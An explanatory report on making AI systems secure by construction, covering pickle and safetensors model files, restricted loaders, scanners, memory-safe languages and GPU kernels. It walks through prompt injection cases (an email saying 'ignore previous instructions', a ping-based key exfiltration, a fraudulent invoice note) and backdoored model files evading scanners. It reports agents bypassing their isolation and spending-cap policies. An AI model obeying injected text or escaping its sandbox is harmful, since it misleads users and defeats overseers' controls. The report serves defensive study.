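# Programming Languages and Tools That Make AI Systems Secure by Construction

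## Secure by construction, and how AI systems are attacked

Software is secure by construction when its design makes a stated class of attack impossible. Whatever input the software receives, an attacker either cannot express the attack or gains nothing by trying it. The protection comes from a programming language, its type system (the rules for which kinds of value an operation accepts), a file format, or a runtime (the program that executes other programs). It does not depend on developers remembering to be careful. In an AI system, it should not depend on a language model behaving well either, because text the model reads can change its behavior.

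Most security work looks for attacks one at a time. Companies scan files for known malware, filter suspicious input, test their programs and patch the flaws they find. This helps, but a test covers only the runs that somebody tried. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), a technical report from Google, sets a much stricter standard for ruling out an attack. Every possible execution must avoid the bad behaviour, including the obscure ones that attackers look for. Testing a sample of executions cannot meet that standard, but two practices from ordinary software come much closer.

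### Two precedents

Many websites keep their records in a database and fetch them with commands in a language named SQL. The easy way to write such a command is to paste the visitor's input into it:

```
query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` as a name closes the quotation mark early. The database then reads the rest of the "name" as part of the command, and since 1 always equals 1, it returns everybody's orders. This is SQL injection. Some developers try to clean the input first, by stripping or escaping dangerous characters. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a US government alert to software makers, describes that approach as brittle and hard to enforce at scale. It recommends a parameterized query:

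```
query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", name)
```

Here the database receives the command with a placeholder in it and receives the name separately. The name fills the placeholder, which can only hold a value to compare. The string that previously returned everybody's orders now matches no customer, so the query returns nothing. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the string as an attack.

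MySQL has supported parameterized queries since 2004. Even so, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. Parameterization works, but it protects only the queries that use it, and developers still build others by pasting strings together.

Google's practice of "safe coding" closes that gap by removing the dangerous option. Kern calls an operation like `query` "risky", meaning that it is safe only if some condition holds when it runs, and the programmer has to make sure that it does. For a database query, the condition is that the command contains no text from an outsider. An ordinary string doesn't record where its characters came from, so code at the call can't check this. A helper function that pastes its argument into a query also passes the risk to its callers. If two hundred functions call the helper,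 all two hundred have to keep outsiders' text out of that argument.

Google's libraries therefore define a new type, `TrustedSqlString`, and a query function that accepts only this type for the command. A program can build a `TrustedSqlString` only from trusted pieces, mainly strings that the developer typed into the source code, because the builder has no method for adding an arbitrary string. A visitor's name can still reach the database, but only through a placeholder. Code that puts the name directly into the command does not compile. Automatic checks also reject any module that calls the raw database function unless experts have put the module on a list of exceptions, which lets them review it first.

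Kern reports that the hundreds of applications on these interfaces have had no reported SQL injection flaw in more than a decade. Google took the same approach to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside another visitor's web page. Kern's earlier article *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) reports that large applications such as Gmail each used to have tens of these flaws a year. Hundreds of applications on the newer frameworks now average less than one report a year combined. These are Google's own figures, and they count only reported flaws. Google can also require thousands of developers to use one set of libraries, which a loose community of open-source projects cannot do.

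Kern describes a way around the new type. A programmer could write a function that rebuilds an outsider's text letter by letter from strings in the source code, and the compiler would accept the result. This hardly matters at Google, because safe coding exists to protect honest developers from their own mistakes, and they do not write such a function by accident. Safe coding offers no assurance against a hostile author, which matters more for AI agents, where a model may write the program after reading an attacker's text.

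### Three ways in

Attackers can target three parts of an AI system: the files that hold trained models, the software that trains and serves those models, and the ordinary code that turns a model into an agent.

A trained model consists mostly of large arrays of numbers. To share one, a developer saves it to a file, which is called serialization, and other people download the file and load it into memory. Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, produces files that are small programs and can run code when loaded. An attacker can therefore publish a model that runs a hidden command on the machine of anyone who loads it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers have found in malicious files on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, including code that steals credentials and code that opens a remote command line for the attacker. Scanners that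 look for forbidden functions catch some of these files. To test such scanners, Kellas and colleagues built two backdoored models and got both past two leading scanners. One model used functions that the scanners missed, and the other reached forbidden functions indirectly.

The software that trains and serves models has an older weakness because much of its speed-critical code is in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it does not own. Such memory errors are easy to make. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes a developer who fixes a memory leak by adding a line that frees an object. Code elsewhere in the program, which the developer did not touch and may not know about, still uses that object. An attacker who can trigger such an error in a model server, for example with a malformed request, may be able to run any code with the server's privileges. In MITRE's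 ranking of software weaknesses, writing outside a buffer is fifth, using freed memory is seventh, and loading untrusted serialized data, the general form of the model-file problem, is fifteenth.

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model requests a tool call, such as reading a file or sending money, and the harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the call and returns the result as more text. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email assistant whose user asks for a summary of the latest email. The harness fetches the email and appends it to the string that already holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. The email contains a line telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and send the whole inbox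 to an outside address, and the model starts forwarding messages one by one. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text that it should only have read.

The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, even though both involve pasting untrusted text into a string. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. Developers therefore have no way to guarantee that the model will treat a piece of text only as data. They can mark off the untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight, or run a detector over it. Each of these measures can make a successful attack less likely, but none rules it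 out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks by adapting to each defence. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes prompt inspection as an arms race in which attackers find a new way to evade each detector.

Attackers already use indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

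If nobody can build the separation inside the model, it has to be built around the model. David C recommends safeguards that involve no language model and that limit what the system can do, whatever text it receives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, argues for treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program. The surrounding system decides which of the model's requests to allow.

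### What a guarantee rests on

Somebody has to write a policy before the surrounding system can decide what to allow. A policy is a machine-readable statement of what a program may do with which data. Much of it concerns effects, which are any interactions between a program and the outside world, such as writing a file, using the network or sending a payment.

One tool for limiting effects is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, network and processes a program can reach. A sandbox doesn't control what a program does with data it is allowed to read, so an agent that may read the customer list and send email can email the list. Capabilities can restrict access more finely. A capability is an unforgeable program value that gives the code holding it access to a resource. For example, only code that has received the value for a folder can open that folder.

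Each of these mechanisms has a trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. For a parameterized query, the trusted base includes the database's parser. For a sandboxed agent, it includes the operating system, the sandbox, the code that checks each request, and the policy itself. A small trusted base is better because there is less to get wrong or attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents under internal evaluation bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies.

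A language model is a poor component of the trusted base because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, and nobody can prove that the model will enforce a policy every time (*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, 2025). For example, in a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps (PYMNTS, *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds*, 2026).

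Even a sound trusted base enforces only the policy it is given. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, once required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for the network command `ping`. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that exploited this exception. Hidden text in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that `ping` performs.

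What counts as a violation also depends on what the user wanted. Dongol imagines an assistant that may send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar gains the attacker nothing, since an honest meeting request would have produced the same reply. But if the assistant also holds a private reset code, an injected instruction to add the code to the reply causes a leak, because no honest request would have released it. Calling an agent "secure" therefore means little unless one also specifies the security policy and which components are assumed to work.

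A security figure also means little without the agent's utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every tool call trivially satisfies the security definition.

### An invoice with an instruction in it

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to read `invoice.txt` and pay it. The agent has two tools, `read_file(path)` and `send_payment(account, amount)`. The file contains a $1,200 bill from a printing firm, with the firm's account number. An attacker who intercepted the file before it reached the user has added a note below the total, saying that the details above are out of date and that $9,500 should be sent to account 9902. The harness runs `read_file` and gives the model the whole text, including the note. If the model follows the note, it requests `send_payment("9902", 9500)`.

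An ordinary harness has no reason to refuse that request. The user asked for a payment, the assistant has the payment tool, and both arguments have the right form. Blocking all payments would block the user's task. So would keeping the file's contents out of the payment, because the amount and the account are given only in the file. The figures the assistant needs and the note it must not obey arrive in the same piece of text, with no reliable mark between them.

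Fraudsters have tried something close to this. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an October 2026 campaign that paired fake invoices of around $88,000, aimed at human readers, with invisible instructions for any AI agent reading the same mailbox.

The attacker in the example can also make a less noticeable change, replacing the printing firm's account number with another one instead of adding a note. The file then contains a false fact but no instruction, and an assistant that does exactly what its user asked pays the wrong person.

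## Model files that carry data and no code

Loading a pickle file means running it. A comment in Python's source code defines a pickle as a program for a virtual "pickle machine". The program is a sequence of instructions, or opcodes, which the machine executes once each, from first to last, until it reaches one named `STOP`. The machine keeps its working values on a stack, a pile that instructions add values to and take values from. This short program rebuilds the complex number 3+4j:

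```
instruction                 stack afterwards
GLOBAL  builtins complex    complex
INT     3                   complex, 3
INT     4                   complex, 3, 4
TUPLE2                      complex, (3, 4)
REDUCE                      3+4j
STOP
```

`GLOBAL` imports `complex`, one of Python's built-in types, and puts it on the stack. The next three instructions put the two arguments on the stack and combine them into a tuple. `REDUCE` takes `complex` and the tuple off the stack, calls `complex` with those arguments, and puts the result back. At `STOP`, Python returns whatever is on top of the stack to the program that loaded the file.

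The file contains the name `complex` but none of its code. Python finds the code on the computer that is loading the file, and by default it will import any function or class named in the file. The official documentation, Python's *pickle*, gives an example that names `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands. The command in the example only prints "hello world", but an attacker could replace it with any other. The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but this barely limits an attacker, because a single call to a powerful function is enough.

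Pickle works this way so that it can store almost any Python object. A programmer who writes a new kind of object can give it a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments needed to rebuild the object. Pickle writes both into the file and calls the function when the file is loaded. Libraries can therefore store their own kinds of objects, but the author of the file chooses which function runs. According to Python's documentation, users should load only pickles they trust and should consider signing files cryptographically to detect tampering. Signing doesn't help when the attacker made the original file.

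PyTorch, the main software library for building AI models, uses pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved model is a ZIP archive that keeps the arrays as raw numbers in separate files, next to a small pickle that records how they fit together. Most of the archive is therefore plain data, and the danger comes from the pickle. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cites an insider attack in which an intern at ByteDance disrupted training on a large cluster, partly by hiding code in checkpoints, the saved copies of a model.

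### The safetensors layout

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, uses a table of arrays instead of a pickle. According to the format's documentation, *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes of a file give the size of the header that follows. The header is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and lists each array (or "tensor") with its name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the arrays' numbers.

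Take an array named `w` with two rows and three columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The first row is 1, 2, 3 and the second is 4, 5, 6. Each number needs 4 bytes, so the data takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The whole file is 89 bytes long:

```
bytes 0-7     57
bytes 8-64    {"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
bytes 65-88   1.0  2.0  3.0  4.0  5.0  6.0
```

A loader reads the number 57, then the next 57 bytes as the header. `F32` is the number type. The two offsets mean that the data for `w` starts at byte 0 of the number block and ends just before byte 24. The loader can check that this range matches the shape. It can then locate every number, because the format stores arrays row by row. For example, the first number of the second row begins 12 bytes into the block. A second array would have to start at offset 24, because the format allows no gaps.

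This layout has no place for instructions. An attacker can name an array `os.system`, but the loader treats the name as a label and never looks up a matching function. The header may also hold free-form notes, but only as text. A correct loader therefore has nothing to execute, whoever made the file. To limit attempts to exhaust a computer's memory, arrays may not overlap, and the library rejects headers larger than 100 MB.

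A safetensors file can't store custom Python objects, so the user needs separate code that defines the network and puts each array in its place. The file format offers no protection if that code is malicious. Safetensors files load faster than ordinary PyTorch files because the header shows where each array is, so a processor can load only the arrays it needs. Hugging Face reports that loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors, down from ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files.

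The guarantee also doesn't cover what the numbers do once the model is running. The library doesn't check them, so a file can contain infinities or the special value "not a number". A more serious problem is a model whose maker trained it to misbehave, such as a spam filter that lets through any message containing a certain phrase. Its weights have the same types and shapes as those of a normal filter, and they load just as safely. The layout also provides no proof of who produced the weights.

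### What the auditors found

A format without code still needs a program to read it, and that program can have flaws. In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the safetensors library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes two person-weeks of work that produced ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity. It rates the library's memory safety "strong", partly because the library is written in Rust, but rates its arithmetic and its handling of input data "weak".

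One medium-severity finding was that the library didn't compare the positions in the header with the actual size of the file, so a file with extra data at the end would still load. The auditors used this to build files that were valid in two formats at once, such as safetensors and ZIP. Two programs could then read the same file as different models, and someone might have inspected only one of them. Hugging Face fixed this by making the library reject files with extra data. The other medium-severity findings were a size calculation that could overflow and too few tests with hostile input.

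The audit also found that a tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run arbitrary code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step. The converted file is safe to load, but a user who converts an untrusted pickle has to be careful about where they run the conversion.

By the end of the review, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It left the tenth, about arrays with no elements, unresolved because PyTorch and other libraries produce such arrays. It also kept the JSON header, which the auditors wanted to replace with a custom binary one. JSON's rules are loose enough that programs can read the same text differently. If a header lists the same name twice, for instance, one program may reject a file that another accepts. The specification now forbids duplicate names, though some parsers may not enforce this.

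EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* stresses that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. This result matters most here, although two people working for a week cannot prove that no such flaw exists, as EleutherAI acknowledges. The result is easier to believe because the library is small. Hugging Face puts it at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the software behind HDF5, an older format for numerical data.

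### Loaders that restrict pickle

Many popular models still come only as pickles, so developers have also tried to make pickle safer. A restricted loader runs the pickle program but limits the functions and classes that the program can reach. Python's loader calls its `find_class` method whenever a pickle refers to a function or class, and a programmer can override that method to allow only the names on a list. The example list in Python's documentation contains a few harmless built-in types, such as `set` and `range`, so a loader that uses it stops the `os.system` pickle with an error.

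PyTorch's version is the weights-only loader. mikaylagawarecki explains that it replaces the ordinary pickle machine with one that cannot import anything while loading and can call only a fixed list of functions and classes. Most of these are needed to rebuild a "state dict", a table that maps a model's parameter names to their arrays. PyTorch (2025) made this loader the default in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025. Files that contain a state dict of ordinary arrays still load as before, but those that contain a whole model object, which PyTorch had long advised against saving, now fail unless the user changes a setting.

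The resulting error message offers the user a choice between adding the missing function to the list and switching the protection off. PyTorch's guidance is to do either only if the file or function is trustworthy, but a user who just wants to run a model may have no good way to judge that. Of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the default list would block.

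The weights-only loader has also had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes one that let a malicious file run commands even with the protection switched on. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and OSV scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6, which made the loader the default, also fixed the flaw, and the database entry followed in April 2025. The researcher who reported it notes in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had described weights-only loading as safe, so the flaw exposed people who had followed the official advice.

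A second flaw became public in January 2026. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes how a malicious file could corrupt memory in the weights-only loader and potentially run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.8. PyTorch (2026) had released the fix in version 2.10 six days before the flaw was published.

PyTorch's documentation now describes some of the weights-only loader's limits. The loader doesn't stop a file from exhausting the computer's resources, and memory corruption may still be possible. A file that loads without trouble can still create objects that cause out-of-bounds reads or writes when other code uses them. Safetensors could have implementation flaws too, but its reader only has to parse a table and copy numbers. The weights-only loader has to execute a program written by a stranger and handle every permitted instruction correctly, so its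 trusted base is larger.

### PickleBall

The weights-only loader applies the same default list to every model. That list is too short for many libraries, but lengthening it for every model would give attackers more to exploit. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each kind of model by analysing the source code of the library that defines it.

The analysis starts from the type of object the user expects to load. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library in which a `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds the class to a list of permitted imports and then examines the types of its attributes. `Tensor` does have the method, which returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall adds this function to the permitted imports and to a second list, of functions that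 the file may call. It continues until no types remain. A benign `Model` doesn't need `os.system`, so that function appears on neither list.

This approach doesn't need the program that trained the model, which its maker seldom publishes. Without that program, though, PickleBall can miss something, such as a training record that the maker attached to the model afterwards. When a file requests an import that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and continues loading, raising an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Many models load this way because they can run without the missing training record.

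Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and the weights-only loader on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 files labelled malicious. A benign model counted as a success if it loaded and gave the same output as with the ordinary loader. PickleBall succeeded on 201 (79.8%) and the weights-only loader on 157 (62.3%). Both stopped all 84 files labelled malicious. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) later examined one of those files and found it harmless, leaving 83 real attacks.

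PickleBall's gain over the weights-only loader came entirely from four libraries, where it loaded 46 of 95 models and the weights-only loader loaded none. PickleBall did worse on a fifth library, where it failed on two models that the weights-only loader accepted. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images. The main cause was that the YOLO files referred to the same library code by inconsistent names, some of which PickleBall didn't recognise.

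Enforcing the lists added 2.62% to loading time on average, and producing them took a median of 14 seconds per library. But the loading overhead is relative to a version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster C version, so users who switch to PickleBall could notice a bigger slowdown.

PickleBall guarantees that it will block any call that isn't needed to rebuild the expected object, but only if its analysis has correct information about the library's types. Python lets programs change types and attributes as they run, so no analysis of the source code can always get that information right. The researchers also had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their tool could process them. When the analysis is inconclusive, it tends to permit too much. For one popular library, for example, it permitted 1,087 imports, while the models used 5. The list of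 functions the file may call is much shorter, at 61, but Kellas and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do harm using only permitted functions. The malicious files in their test were not designed to do this.

### Scanners and false alarms

Scanners mostly check function names against a list, and users can still load a flagged file. Kellas and colleagues compared their system with two scanners, and Qin and colleagues tested four scanners on a larger collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious files.

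| Tool | Type | Tested by | Benign models blocked or flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only loader | Restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 37.7% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Scanner | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 47.6% |
| ModelScan | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
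| PickleScan | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 0.7% | 0% |

The figures from Qin and colleagues cover only the files that each scanner could analyse. ModelScan could analyse 79% of the collection, and the others at least 98%.

False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. At PickleScan's rate, a company that checked 1,000 harmless pickles would get about 287 warnings, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them. Hugging Face uses PickleScan on its site. Among 8,859 recent pickle files from popular repositories there, Qin and colleagues found 2,998 labeled "caution" and 21 labeled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Including those 21 files in their test collection raises the older scanners' false-alarm rates by a few percentage points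 at most.

Most of the 21 were YOLO models that use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Malware can use `getattr` too, so finding it in a file doesn't show whether the file is malicious. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines how a file uses such functions. It steps through the pickle program and records the risky imports and calls without executing them. It then gives the relevant part of the record to a language model, which judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else. This takes about 4 seconds per file, while the older scanners take a quarter of a second or less.

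DITTO's low error rate depends on the language model it uses. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it caught all 92 malicious files. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it caught all 92 and raised no false alarms. In about a third of DITTO's false alarms, the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. Text from the suspect file also reaches the language model, which makes prompt injection possible. DITTO caught the one such attack that Qin and colleagues tried, but they accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

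## Memory-safe languages for the software that runs models

Most developers write AI programs in Python, but Python is too slow for the arithmetic inside a model. When a program multiplies two matrices, Python passes them to compiled code, usually written in C++ for the main processor or in CUDA, NVIDIA's dialect of C++, for a graphics processor (GPU). These languages let programmers decide exactly where data sits in memory, which helps experts make models run fast but also makes programmers responsible for getting every address right.

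A program keeps an array in a buffer, a block of memory with a fixed size. If C++ code writes an eleventh number into a buffer with room for ten, it can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that is the address of a function the program will call later, an attacker who controls the number can make the program run code of their choosing. Reading past the end of a buffer can leak the data stored after it, which in a model server could include secret keys or other users' conversations.

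### Flaws in model servers

llama.cpp is a popular C and C++ program for running language models. It loads models from GGUF files, which describe each array's dimensions much as safetensors files do. To find out how much memory an array needs, llama.cpp multiplies its dimensions, and the result can be too large for the computer's number type. A number stored in 8 bits, for example, can't exceed 255, so 20 × 20 wraps around to 144 instead of 400. A program that reserves 144 bytes and then writes 400 has overrun its buffer. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in llama.cpp. A malicious file could declare an array of exabytes for which the program calculated a size of about 4 MB, and the resulting overflow could let the attacker run code.

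NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes another overflow in llama.cpp's file loader, which remained because the fix for a similar bug missed some areas. In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) reported a third overflow, in the code that restores saved session data. To exploit it, an attacker needs write access to the folder where llama.cpp saves that data.

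vLLM, a widely used model server, had a flaw that began in Python and ended in a memory error. It accepts prompts as arrays of numbers as well as text. An array that is mostly zeros can be stored compactly as a list of the other values and their positions. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* explains that PyTorch 2.8.0 had turned off its integrity checks on such arrays by default, and vLLM did not validate them sufficiently itself. When PyTorch expanded a malicious array to its full form, it could write outside the buffer, crashing the server and potentially letting the sender run code. vLLM fixed this in version 0.11.1.

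NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server had a similar weakness in the messages its processes exchange. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025), a malformed message could cause a write past the end of a buffer. An attacker could exploit this flaw without logging in and, by combining it with others, run code as root, the most privileged account on the machine. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws that began with a minor information leak and could give an attacker complete control of the server.

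### Ownership and borrowing

Rust is a language for the same low-level work as C++, but its compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, written `&`, but the reference may not outlast the value. The following program breaks that rule:

```
let weights = vec![0.5, 0.25];
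let first = &weights[0];
drop(weights);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first number in the array, the third frees the array, and the fourth tries to print the borrowed number. The Rust compiler rejects this program, whereas the equivalent C++ program would compile and might print garbage. This rule catches the mistake described earlier of freeing an object that other code still uses.

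A `&` reference only allows reading, while a `&mut` reference also allows writing. At any time, a value may have either one `&mut` reference or any number of `&` references, but not both. This rule prevents one part of a program from changing or moving data while another part is reading it.

When the compiler can't tell whether an array index will be in range, Rust checks it as the program runs and stops with an error if it is too large. Rust's default settings for released programs still let a multiplication wrap around, as in llama.cpp, but in safe Rust the write that followed would fail its bounds check. An attacker might still be able to crash the server, but could not overwrite neighbouring memory.

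Some necessary code, such as calls to C libraries or direct access to hardware, doesn't fit these rules. Rust allows it inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where a programmer may follow raw pointers (plain memory addresses) and call functions whose safety the compiler can't check. Most of Rust's other checks still apply there. The trusted base of a Rust program therefore includes its unsafe blocks, any C or C++ code it calls, and the compiler.

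A mistake in code that bypasses a language's memory protections can expose private data, as happened in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Ollama is written largely in Go, another memory-safe language. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Ollama used Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses those protections, when converting GGUF files. If a file declared an array larger than the data it contained, Ollama read past the end of the buffer. An attacker could obtain whatever was there, including secret keys and other users' conversations. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from Cyera, which found the flaw, counts about 300,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet.

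### Rust libraries and the GPU boundary

Developers can already build and run models in Rust. Hugging Face maintains Candle, a machine-learning framework, and another group develops Burn, a deep-learning framework. mistral.rs runs language models, and CubeCL lets programmers write GPU code for several makers' hardware. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) explains that Rust's ownership guarantees are usually lost when a program on the main processor starts a kernel, a function that runs on the GPU, because the program passes it raw pointers.

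The flaws above were in code that handles files and requests, where ordinary Rust can help. Kernels are harder because thousands of threads run the same function at once and share memory. To add two arrays, each thread might run this line with a different value of `i`:

```
c[i] = a[i] + b[i]
```

All the threads need to write to `c`, but Rust allows only one `&mut` reference to it. The program is safe if every thread has its own `i`, but the compiler can't establish that from this line. So programmers who wrote kernels in Rust often had to use raw pointers.

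A program has a data race when two threads use the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. Elibol and colleagues give an example from an attention kernel, which does part of the computation in a language model. The programmer left one coordinate out of an index, so several groups of threads wrote to the same place. The kernel compiled and ran, but at least 98% of its output was wrong, and about 8% of the output changed from one run to the next.

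### Types for thousands of threads

*Descend* (2023) introduced a GPU language that extends Rust's ownership rules to threads. Programmers specify how work is divided among the GPU's threads and use "views" to describe which part of an array each thread may access. The compiler rejects a program if those accesses could cause a data race. In benchmarks, Descend programs were not significantly slower than handwritten CUDA. But Bansal, Sainati and colleagues point out in *Modular GPU Programming with Typed Perspectives* (2025) that Descend doesn't support tensor cores, the GPU circuits that modern AI kernels depend on to multiply small matrices quickly.

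cuTile Rust, the system that Elibol and colleagues built at NVIDIA and Hugging Face, divides the output array before the kernel starts. A simplified kernel for adding two arrays looks like this:

```
fn add(out: &mut Tensor, a: &Tensor, b: &Tensor) {
    let sum = a.load_like(out) + b.load_like(out);
    out.store(sum);
}
```

Suppose the output has 1,024 numbers and the calling program splits it into pieces of 128. The GPU then runs eight copies of the kernel, and `out` gives each copy exclusive access to one piece. The programmer writes the kernel as if each copy ran on a single thread, and the compiler spreads each copy's work over many threads. No copy can write to another's piece, because `store` doesn't take an index.

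Elibol and colleagues prove that kernels in safe cuTile Rust have no data races. Each copy of a kernel can write only to its own piece of the output, which doesn't overlap the other pieces or the inputs, so two copies can't conflict. Within one copy, the compiler keeps reads and writes to the output in order. The proof assumes that the cuTile compiler, its runtime and the underlying NVIDIA software work correctly.

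The types do not rule out every out-of-bounds access, so cuTile Rust also needs bounds checks. Checking at every access made two test kernels 17% and 22% slower. The compiler can often prove that a check is unnecessary or move it out of the busiest loop, sometimes to a single test before the kernel starts. This reduced the slowdown to between zero and 2%.

Some common operations still need unsafe code in cuTile Rust, including those in which many copies add to the same total. Grout, an engine for the Qwen3 language models, has 25 cuTile kernels, of which 22 are safe. The other three contain six one-line unsafe blocks in total. Grout also sends its large matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library, so cuBLAS is part of its trusted base. On one consumer GPU, Grout generated 171 tokens per second, compared with 164 for vLLM and 166 for SGLang, another popular engine. These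 tests ran one request at a time, while commercial servers usually process many together.

*GPU Offload in Rust* (Drehwald, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to both NVIDIA and AMD hardware. Its library offers several ways of dividing an array so that no two threads receive overlapping parts. Whoever adds a new way must write correct unsafe code, but people who use it can write ordinary safe Rust. Fast kernels also use "shared memory", a small scratchpad through which nearby threads exchange data. Dividing it among the threads would prevent this exchange, so Drehwald and colleagues still access it through raw pointers.

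Prism, a language by Bansal and colleagues, targets a different error. A common tensor-core instruction works only if a correctly aligned group of 32 threads executes it together. A CUDA program that puts this instruction inside a condition that only 30 threads meet will compile, but its result is undefined. Prism's types record which group of threads is executing each piece of code, so its compiler rejects such a program. Prism does not yet guarantee that programs are free of data races, but Bansal and colleagues expect that restricting how programs divide arrays would guarantee this.

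In *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026), the programmer has to prove that a kernel is safe. The programmer specifies what memory access each function needs, such as permission to read two matrices and write one cell of a third. Kuiper checks the proof before producing CUDA code, and can check that the kernel computes the right answer. This takes a lot of work. One matrix multiplication for tensor cores needed 2,738 lines, from which Kuiper generated 137 lines of CUDA. CUDA has no official formal definition, so Kuiper relies on its designers' reading of NVIDIA's documentation. Kuiper also doesn't yet check that all the required threads execute a tensor-core instruction together.

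| System | GPU | Test | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuTile Rust | B200 | Matrix multiplication | 98% of cuBLAS |
| Prism | H100 | Matrix multiplication | Within 15% of cuBLAS |
| Kuiper, without tensor cores | RTX 3050, A6000, A100 | Matrix multiplication | 86% to 111% of cuBLAS |
| Kuiper, with tensor cores | RTX 3050, A6000, A100 | Matrix multiplication | 87%, 78% and about 40% of cuBLAS |
| GPU Offload in Rust | H100 | Scientific computing benchmarks | 11% faster to 46% slower than CUDA |

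A performance gap in this table may have causes other than safety. On the A100, Kuiper's tensor-core kernel was about as fast as a handwritten CUDA version of the same algorithm, and both lacked optimisations that cuBLAS probably uses. For large matrices, the speed of cuTile Rust's safe kernel was within 0.2% of an unsafe version's, though Elibol and colleagues measured this before making some safety fixes to the code that launches kernels.

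### Google's experience with Android

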